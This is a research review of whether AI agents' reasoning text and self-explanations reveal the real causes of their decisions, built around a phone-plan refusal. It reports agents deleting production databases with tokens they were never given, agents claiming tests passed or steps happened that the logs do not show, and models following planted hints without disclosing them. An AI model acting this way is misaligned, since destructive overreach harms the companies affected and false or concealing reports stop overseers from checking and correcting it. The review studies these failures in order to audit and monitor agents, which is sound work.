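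The most recent results cover eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are no longer the newest but are much closer to what companies use. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly. A simple hint placed a wrong answer in the data surrounding the question. A complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. They then computed

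Δ = (rate of following the hint without mentioning it) − (rate of choosing that answer with no hint)

For simple hints, Δ was positive for every model, ranging from 0.03 for two open-weight models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but nearly always disclosed them. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models failed to work out the complex hints or became less willing to follow them once they had to reason about them openly.

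A rule such as "no plan changes after a late payment" is more like a simple hint than a complex one, because a model can probably apply it without writing anything down. The argument about hard problems therefore offers little reassurance about the phone-plan refusal. But the models didn't leave out everything they could have. Dhoot and colleagues tried five types of calculated hint, and no model followed any type without mentioning it more than 30% of the time, even where it could have worked out the hint without reasoning text. The researchers suspect that training encourages models to write such things down, and warn that models might stop doing so if training penalises what the text reveals.

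They also studied one open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of training. After an early stage, it often found the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After a later stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer itself.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right if the rest of the reasoning describes steps the model really used. But the missing factor may be the one that decided a customer's case. If the agent would have approved her request but for a remark in her account notes, reasoning that mentions only the policy would not help her.

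The problem also arises when researchers don't plant hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases in Qwen3-8B's responses to ordinary user prompts, including some in which the reasoning omitted important parts of the decision. It also cites earlier work in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X, and gave reasoning that supported each answer.

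### Facts that arrive through a tool

In most of these experiments, the hint is in the user's message. A customer-service agent gets most of its facts from tool results, and models appear to be worse at recording the influence of those results.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They also gave each model information about the user's leanings, with the same wording either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

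The researchers measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that matched the preference. Every model stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, with a gap ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated it less often with raw material than with a summary, so raw material from a tool gave the lowest rate. The customer's payment history would reach the agent in this form, as a tool result listing dates and amounts.

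An obvious remedy is to instruct the agent to name the source of each relevant fact and explain how it shaped the answer. Gema and colleagues tested this by multiplying the share of answers that matched the preference by the share of those answers with no stated decision to tailor. The instruction narrowed the gap in this measure between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about tailoring to the user's message, not because they became more open about tailoring to the tool result.

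These results concern opinions rather than account decisions, and the researchers supplied the tool call instead of letting the model choose it. They used a language model to judge the reasoning. A second judge more often classified the reasoning as stating a decision, but the main comparisons held with both judges.

### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes in a series of layers as it processes text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers. If a probe can predict a tool call before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning it then writes may only justify a choice it has already made.

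Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two sets of tasks:

- When2Call has 3,652 multiple-choice examples and 300 that a language model grades. Each consists of a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response is to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help.
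- From BFCL, a test of tool use, they took simple requests that a tool could fulfil and requests that matched none of the available tools.

They first ran the models normally and recorded whether each run called a tool. Let x be the activations at one layer and one point in the text. The probe estimates the probability of a tool call as

ŷ = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w until ŷ is close to 1 for runs that called a tool and close to 0 for runs that didn't. The researchers trained separate probes for different layers and for nine points in the text, from just before the reasoning to just after it. They tested the probes on examples left out of training.

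Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random run with a tool call above a random run without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both tests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions from before the reasoning matched those from the end of it more than 80% of the time.

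To find out whether these activations affect the decision, the researchers changed them, a technique called steering. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning over runs that called a tool (μ₊) and over runs that didn't (μ₋). The difference gives a direction v, which they added to the model's activations h:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table shows how many decisions changed at the strongest setting, out of 100 examples in each case.

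| Model | Test | Tool call prevented | Tool call forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 (45 in another of the paper's tables) | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decisions changed. The effect was therefore specific to the tool-call direction, though many decisions stayed the same even when the researchers steered with it.

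In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Normally the model reasons that it can't play a song and tells the user so. Under steering, it still begins by reasoning that the request is about playing music, but then suggests that the user may mean the volume tool, concludes that using it is correct, and sets the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, both gave the same classification to 58 of the forced tool calls. In 53 of these, the reasoning included a made-up fact, setting or user intention to support the call. When steering prevented a call, the reasoning more often became long and hesitant. In one case, the model decided not to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton, and its stated reason was that the user hadn't named the state.

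In these runs, the researchers changed the decision by steering the model, but the reasoning text gives a different reason. This is strong evidence that fluent reasoning can accompany an action it didn't cause, but weaker evidence that models normally decide first and reason afterwards. The researchers computed v from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model read the request and throughout its output, so the steering may have changed the decision by changing the reasoning.

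Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B by changing one verb in coding requests. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They then applied this direction, unchanged, to telecom conversations from τ²-Bench, which are much like the phone-plan case. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70% of turns where the model would have replied in text. With a random direction of the same size, the figures were 1.5% and 0%.

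Gong and colleagues also found that the instructions for formatting a tool call were enough to make the model call a tool on almost any coding task. An agent might therefore open a record partly because of formatting instructions that would be unlikely to appear in its reasoning text. But they ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. They also studied whether it called a tool, not which one it chose, so their result can't explain why an agent opened the payment history instead of the call records.

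### A decision that becomes readable late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) came to a nearly opposite conclusion. It studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent, much as an agent decides whether to act or hold back. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of the points, for example to correct a mistake.

The experiment used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning. Before the reasoning began, a probe on the model's activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations revealed little beyond the text. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

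Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of cutting it off therefore came from disrupting the format rather than from losing the content of the second half. The 12.6-percentage-point difference suggests that the content of the first half had a modest influence.

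The researchers trained another version of Qwen3-8B to output the decision directly, and it did better than the original model did with reasoning. It scored 0.620 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives speaking and staying silent equal weight, compared with 0.536 for the original. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the original. The trained version wrote no reasoning for anyone to inspect, but a probe could predict its decision almost perfectly (0.997) before it produced any output. The original model did much worse without reasoning, speaking at nearly every opportunity and scoring only 0.096.

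### A readable answer is not yet a decision

Both papers treat a probe's success as a sign that the model has made, or is making, its decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) points out another possibility. A model often names several options in its reasoning before it settles on one. Just before it writes an option's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name, and a probe may detect this information instead of the decision.

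To separate the two, they gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the reasoning first named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe to predict the candidate that the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance, and the second only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6%. With K candidates, they define the gap as

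Δ = [accuracy on next name − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy on final answer − 1/K]

averaging the chance terms over the puzzles. The gap was about 0.70 here and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Suppose the phone company's agent writes "I could refer her to staff, but the policy covers this". A probe applied just before the word "refer" might indicate a referral even if the agent then declines. Someone who read the probe's output as a decision would conclude that the agent had changed its mind.

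Han and colleagues found the reverse pattern on general-knowledge questions with Qwen3-8B. Their probes predicted the final answer much better than the next option, even before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the researchers can't tell which difference reversed the result. They also tried to steer the model's final answer, but their method changed none of 400 answers in a preliminary check, so they drew no causal conclusion. Their argument is about how to interpret probes, and they tested answers to questions rather than tool calls.

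### Why the findings differ

Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. The request and the list of tools often determine whether the model calls one. If the list is empty, readers don't need the model's reasoning to predict that it won't call a tool. Whether to interrupt a conversation is a matter of judgement, which is harder to predict from the wording.

Mendi and Bent also compared their probe with a classifier that saw only the text, while Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results include no such comparison. Esakkiraja and colleagues' early scores of over 0.90 could therefore partly reflect how easy the examples are to predict from the request. Mendi and Bent's early result also depends on the set-up, because they found a modest signal before the reasoning when they used complete conversations instead of the short extracts they mainly used.

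Han and colleagues' objection applies more directly to Mendi and Bent's late result than to their early one. At the end of the reasoning, the model is about to output its decision, and the text may already contain it, so a probe there is almost certain to score high. Before the reasoning, the tool call may still be hundreds of tokens away. A probe at that point might detect a tendency to call a tool, or just the features of the request that make a call likely.

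What researchers train the probe to predict also matters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report AUROCs of 0.89–0.96 before any output, but their probe predicts whether the model needs a tool to get the right answer, and a model can need a tool without calling it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes for the need and the action, and finds that a simple probe can also predict the action.

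Information can be readable from a model's activations without affecting what the model does. Steering tests for an effect, and experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues and by Gong and colleagues show that the tool-call direction has one. Mendi and Bent's probes don't test this, though their comparison with filler text provides some separate evidence that the reasoning matters. These findings are compatible, because a model can start with a strong tendency to call a tool and its reasoning can still change the outcome in some cases. None of the experiments establishes how often each happens when a large commercial model handles a customer's account.

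### Hidden reasoning and changed decisions

A company may not receive the model's full reasoning. Anthropic returns none by default for Claude Opus 5.5, and other providers may return only a summary. If a summary doesn't mention the customer's location, the company can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it. The company also can't use probes or steering if only the provider can access the model's activations.

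The company could ask the agent to write its reasons in the ordinary output instead, but this can change what the agent does. Sun and colleagues instructed models to consider, before acting, whether they needed a tool. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the company would still have to compare the agent's decisions with and without the instruction.

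If an agent refused a customer with its reasoning switched off, and an engineer investigating the complaint repeated the run with reasoning switched on, the new reasoning would reflect a different way of deciding, even if it led to the same refusal. In Mendi and Bent's tests, switching on reasoning made a model that nearly always spoke miss most of its chances to speak.

### Checking the reasoning before the agent acts

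Software can check reasoning text before an action takes effect, and some of these checks are quite reliable. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), agents played poker and wrote down their estimate of their chances, the rule they were using and their decision. Wang then checked whether the action matched the stated decision, and whether the decision followed from the stated estimate and rule.

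The action almost always matched the stated decision. The mismatch rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When Wang tried to extract the decision from free text instead of a labelled line, the apparent mismatch rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose to 26.4%, mostly because the software picked out options the agent had only mentioned instead of the one it had chosen.

The agent's decision didn't always follow from its stated reasons. In one poker hand, the agent estimated a 42% chance of winning and restated a rule under which it should have raised, but then only called. About a third of the Claude Haiku 4.5 errors that Wang could interpret were of this kind, and 99.5% of those erred toward caution. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner made them much less often.

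The phone company could ask its agent to write similar lines giving the number of late payments, the rule and the decision. Software could check the number against the payment record and the rule against the policy, and hold back any refusal that didn't follow from them. This would catch an agent that correctly states that the policy allows one late payment and that the customer has made one, but still refuses.

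Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, propose a more elaborate check. Their system generates several lines of reasoning, selects a varied set, and looks for faults such as a missing assumption, a contradiction or an unjustified inference. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the check until it finds no more, and only then does the agent act. They measure unfaithfulness as the share of steps that lack support:

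U = (1/L) × (number of steps whose support score is below ε)

where L is the number of steps and ε is a chosen threshold. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of exactly correct answers on one test that requires several facts was 43.7%, compared with 38.3% for ordinary reasoning and 43.1% for a method in which several copies of a model debate.

Yuan and colleagues use "faithful" to mean supported by the available evidence, which is closer to what this report calls justification. Their checks stop unjustified decisions, but passing them doesn't show what caused the action. A line such as "two late payments, so the policy rules this out" could pass every check and still not be what made the agent decline. A company that uses such a system should also keep the original text, since the corrected version may no longer show how the agent went wrong.

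### What the company can tell the customer

Reasoning text can show what the agent wrote and when. If "check whether she qualifies" appears in the log before the customer's payment history, the company can say that the agent recorded this purpose before it saw her payments. That is better evidence than a purpose the agent gives when she complains, but it doesn't establish that the purpose made the agent open the record.

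The text is also useful for finding mistakes. If the agent wrote that three payments were late and the record shows two, the employee can verify the error without knowing anything about the model. If the agent mentioned the customer's neighbourhood as a reason for caution, the company should investigate, even though the remark may not have affected the outcome. But if the agent never mentioned her neighbourhood, that is weak evidence that the neighbourhood played no part, particularly if the agent learned of it from a tool result.

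Much the same applies to alternatives. If the agent wrote that it could refer her to staff but that a company rule discouraged this, referral is a stated alternative. Reruns can then test whether the agent was likely to choose referral and whether the rule changed its decision.

Until someone has run those tests, the company can accurately say "the agent recorded two late payments as its reason", but the reasoning text alone isn't enough evidence to say "you were refused because of two late payments". Given the invented rerun results, the company could tell her that the late payments were a cause, and it would have learned what to test from the reasoning text.

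## Can the agent explain its decision afterwards?

When the phone company's customer asks why the agent refused her, it can answer within seconds. The answer will probably sound reasonable, and it may be right. But the model writes it after the decision, from the text of the run, and anyone who read the same text could often have written much the same thing.

### How the model produces the answer

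Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the decision and the explanation as two computations. In slightly simplified notation:

Y = f(X, U₁)

Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

X is the context, Y is the decision and Z is the explanation. U₁ and U₂ are everything else that affects each output, such as the model's general tendencies and randomness in sampling. The explanation depends on what the agent decided (Y), but not necessarily on how it decided (f).

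A true explanation is possible after the decision. To answer the customer, the model reprocesses the earlier text or reuses stored results from the first time, so traces of the real cause may remain in its activations. But *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees the explanation draws on those traces.

The agent's context may also be missing information that was there when it made the decision. The software may have replaced part of the chat with a summary, or left out the reasoning text. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found reasoning text in only 11.5% of 5,851 recorded sessions with coding agents, with a median length of 40 characters. If the customer opens a new chat a month later, the agent may have only a note on her account that reads "plan change declined". The company may also have switched to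 a newer model, which would write "I declined because..." about a decision another model made.

Eftekharizadeh tested whether models' after-the-fact explanations mention a known cause of their answers. Small models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their answers. Three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, did so in 6.4%. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had rejected the expert's answer (16.7%) than when it had followed it (3.1%). Larger models might do better. The explanations were also limited to 48 tokens, though a search for mentions missed in the first count found only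 eight.

An agent could still use the expert's choice internally when it writes an explanation that never names the expert. To test this, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations left over from the decision and measured whether the explanation shifted. The largest shift came from editing a direction that encoded which option the expert had named. But a direction built the same way from scrambled labels produced 61–76% of that shift, so most of it had nothing to do with the expert. One model passed this kind of check on one measure, but the edits being compared differed in size. It is therefore still unclear whether explanations reuse the real cause of a decision.

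### People also misreport their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a similar problem in people. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had played a part when the researchers asked.

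Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, without observing the real cause. Outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to suggest the same reasons. On this view, people's explanations are right when the real cause also seems plausible, which may be most of the time.

Late payments are a plausible reason to refuse a customer, so an agent that guessed at its reasons would often be right to cite them. It would be less likely to mention the order of its tools, just as the shoppers didn't mention the order of the stockings. The comparison has limits, because a person remembers making the choice, while the model has only the text and whatever it computes from it. But a company can rerun an agent from the same point, which is impossible with a shopper, who would remember the first time.

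### The agent that deleted a company's database

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The database held its clients' reservations and customer records.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, that it had acted on its own to "fix" the credentials, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive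 solution. It also listed the safety rules it had broken.

Crane calls this reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and his own account gives the same motive. Futurism noted that his story relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself and is therefore not wholly reliable. The parts of the reply differ in how anyone could check them:

| What the agent wrote | What could check it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the volume | Railway's records |
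| Nobody had asked it to | The instructions and messages in the run |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | The log of its tool calls |
| It guessed that only the test environment would be affected | Any reasoning text from before the deletion, and reruns that state what the volume contains |
| It wanted to fix the credentials | Reruns without the credential problem |
| It should have asked first | Nothing, because this is a judgement about what would have been right |

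Railway confirmed the first item. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports on the company's behalf that the agent sent a valid deletion request with a token that gave access to the whole account, and that Railway has since recovered the data. He also writes that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. That may be true, but neither the request nor the token shows it.

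The model didn't need to remember anything to write the list of broken rules, even though the list sounds like a confession. If the rules and the deletion were both in the context when Crane asked his question, the model could compare them. Its answer doesn't show whether the rules influenced it at the time of the deletion.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent "admitted" to panicking in response to empty queries, a claim nobody could test. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, which proved wrong when he recovered it. The wording of his questions may have influenced the agent's answers. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* recounts that Lemkin even asked the agent to write a grovelling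 letter of apology. A model that receives such a request will probably express guilt and cite human motives whatever caused the deletion.

### How much of a run does an agent report?

Agents also describe their work without being asked to explain it. A coding agent typically ends a task with a summary, which developers often rely on instead of reading the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions from real developers, containing 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounted for 83% of the sessions.

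They used three records from each session: the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. A language model picked out the planned steps and the claims in the report. The researchers then sorted everything into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, and matched the claims to the log. They define omission as

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

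On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions (an omission score of 0.906). Another model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's code.

Reports inevitably leave out some actions, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as mentioning only one update. The figure still shows that a short report can't replace the log. An agent that read ten records to handle a complaint might tell the customer about only one of them.

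Some claims had no basis in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had uploaded its changes when it had only checked their status. The researchers read 99 of the claims that were harder to match and found no supporting action for 63 of them. They don't estimate how common unsupported claims are across all reports, because the judgments of the model they used to check claims matched their own poorly and were too lenient.

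### When reports drift towards the plan

Agents abandoned about 28% of the steps in their stated plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the reports then described what the agent had done or what it had planned to do. Let P, L and R be the sequences of action types in the plan, the log and the report. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both of two records in the same order, with gaps allowed. They define

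divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose the phone company's agent plans to read the account, read the payment history and change the plan, but stops after the two reads. It then reports that it read the account and changed the plan. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The report fits entirely within the plan, but only half of it fits the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Here the customer would be expecting a cheaper plan that she doesn't have.

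In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, median repair was zero, so reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to match the log unless the agent had departed from its plan, in which case they tended to match the plan.

Part of this pattern follows from the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the log also contains everything the report shares with the plan, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence × |P| / |R|, so higher divergence leaves room for higher repair whatever the agent writes. The analysis controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove the link. The drift may well be real, and the unsupported claims show that agents do report steps they never took. But the correlation probably exaggerates the drift.

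These were coding agents, and they reported what they had done but not why. An agent's account of its actions can be checked against a log, but checking its stated reasons takes another kind of test.

### The best evidence for self-explanation

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It uses 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which cover subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair usually differ in no more than two features, such as a patient's age.

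For each pair, the test runs as follows:

1. The model under test gives a yes-or-no answer to the first case and explains it.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the second case.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again with the explanation in view.
4. The model under test answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

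The researchers averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. This removed 9.55 of the 27.50 percentage points of error, a gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It varied greatly by subject, from an average of 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

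Without explanations, predictors too often expected the answer to change when it didn't. Seeing an explanation reduced this error, so revealing how the model decides was not the only way the explanations helped. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The models gave the answer and the explanation in random order, so some explanations came before the answer and were not post-hoc.

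To find out whether a model knows anything special about itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from an outsider's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
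| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The advantage was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This counts against the strong claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. Gemma 3 models write no separate reasoning text, so their advantage can't come from reading it. But outsiders' explanations achieved 88–95% of the gain, which fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that most of an explanation comes from judging what is plausible. The rest might reflect general self-knowledge, such as knowledge of a tendency to give age a lot of weight, rather than a memory of the particular decision.

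The result also suggests that a newer model's explanation of an older model's decision might be nearly as useful for prediction as the older model's own. But the substitute models in this experiment had all given the same answer as the model they replaced. The experiment didn't test how well a newer model would explain the refusal of a customer's request that it would have approved.

Some explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men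 and women, it swerved. A phone company's agent could similarly tell one customer that "the policy allows no exceptions" and then make an exception for another.

### What a yes-or-no test leaves out

In these tests, the model received all the facts at once and gave one of two answers, but an agent chooses which facts to collect, and each choice affects the next. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that an agent's explanation has to account for the sequence of actions and tool calls as well as the final output.

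The explanation "I declined because of two late payments" might help someone predict what the agent would do if the customer had paid on time. It wouldn't help them predict whether the agent opens the payment history of a customer who only asks about coverage abroad, or whether it declines a request or refers the customer to staff, since both leave the plan unchanged. The same method could cover these questions if a predictor had to guess the agent's next tool call with and without its explanation, but Mayne and colleagues didn't test tool calls.

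The measure is an average, so a customer can't tell from a 35% gain whether the explanation she received is one of the misleading ones. Models also sometimes answer the same case differently, so even a perfect explanation can't make their answers fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 78%, and the measured gain was 36%.

### Reports that change with a tool's description

A company may want its agent to report how confident it is, or whether it had difficulty with a case. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each tool call, they rated their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Szeider treats the ratings only as outputs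 and does not claim that the models feel anything.

Some runs included a tool described as clearing the model's internal buffers and returning it to a neutral state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model. The soothing description alone was enough to produce the full drop. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress, the drop persisted in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

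Szeider suggests that the reports may be unfaithful, or that they may accurately reflect a change the description caused inside the model, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Either way, the ratings didn't reflect how the task was going. The phone company could run a similar check by adding a tool called "confirm compliance" that always returns "complete". If the agent then reports more confidence in its refusals, the company shouldn't use that confidence to decide which cases need review.

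The experiment shows that wording elsewhere in the context can change what a model reports about itself. It doesn't show that an agent's later account of why it refused a customer is false, because the models gave these ratings during the run, and the ratings described a state rather than a reason for a decision.

### "I would have decided otherwise if..."

A counterfactual explanation would be especially useful to the customer, because she can learn from it what to change. The agent might say, "I would have changed your plan if your April payment had been on time." Unlike a claim about the agent's motive, this claim is easy to test with reruns. It is false if either late payment alone was enough for the agent to refuse.

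Two studies from 2025 found models unreliable at this. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, asked models to alter an input so that their own answer would change. The models sometimes failed to produce a suitable alteration, and when they did produce one, their answer to the altered input often wasn't the one they had predicted. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, an earlier paper by Mayne and other colleagues, found that models could usually change their answer if they were free to make large alterations. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they typically made one too small to change the answer.

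In the phone-plan case, "if you had paid on time for the past five years" would probably be true but would set the customer far too demanding a target. "If your April payment had been three days earlier" would be more precise, but meeting that target might make no difference.

In a simpler test, Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or a hint into a prompt, recorded whether the model's answer changed, and asked the model whether the insertion had changed it. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, did hardly better than chance. The correlation between what the models said and what had happened was between −0.01 and 0.11.

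### Training models to name what mattered

The same researchers then tried to train this ability. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

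Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the decision and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for each explanation is

r = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

The training data contained equal numbers of insertions that changed the answer and insertions that didn't, so a model couldn't do well by mentioning every insertion or none. Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness over a whole dataset as the correlation between I and M.

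Training raised this correlation from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3 with inserted words, and to 0.66 and 0.61, respectively, with hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". On balanced data, a correlation of 0.66 means the explanation was right about the insertion in at most 83% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The trained models also did well on datasets not used in training, with a correlation of up to 0.69.

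When the models were trained only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had mattered, they learned to detect influence but often failed to mention it when explaining a decision in their own words. A company's agent could therefore correctly answer "Did my late payments matter?" but leave out the late payments when the customer asks an open question.

Models trained to disclose inserted words hardly learned to disclose hints. The best such result was a correlation of 0.18, for Llama, and training on hints did not help models disclose inserted words. Teaching a phone company's agent to mention late payments might therefore not teach it to mention the wording of a tool description. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they had found no influence, which leaves less for a reviewer to check.

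The researchers labelled which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the labels as the models changed. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old labels, and the researchers didn't measure how much this happened. They also ran the models without random sampling, so each insertion either changed the answer or didn't. An agent that declines in 72 of 100 reruns would need a reward based on probabilities, which would take many more runs to calculate.

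### Did the agent consider the alternatives it names?

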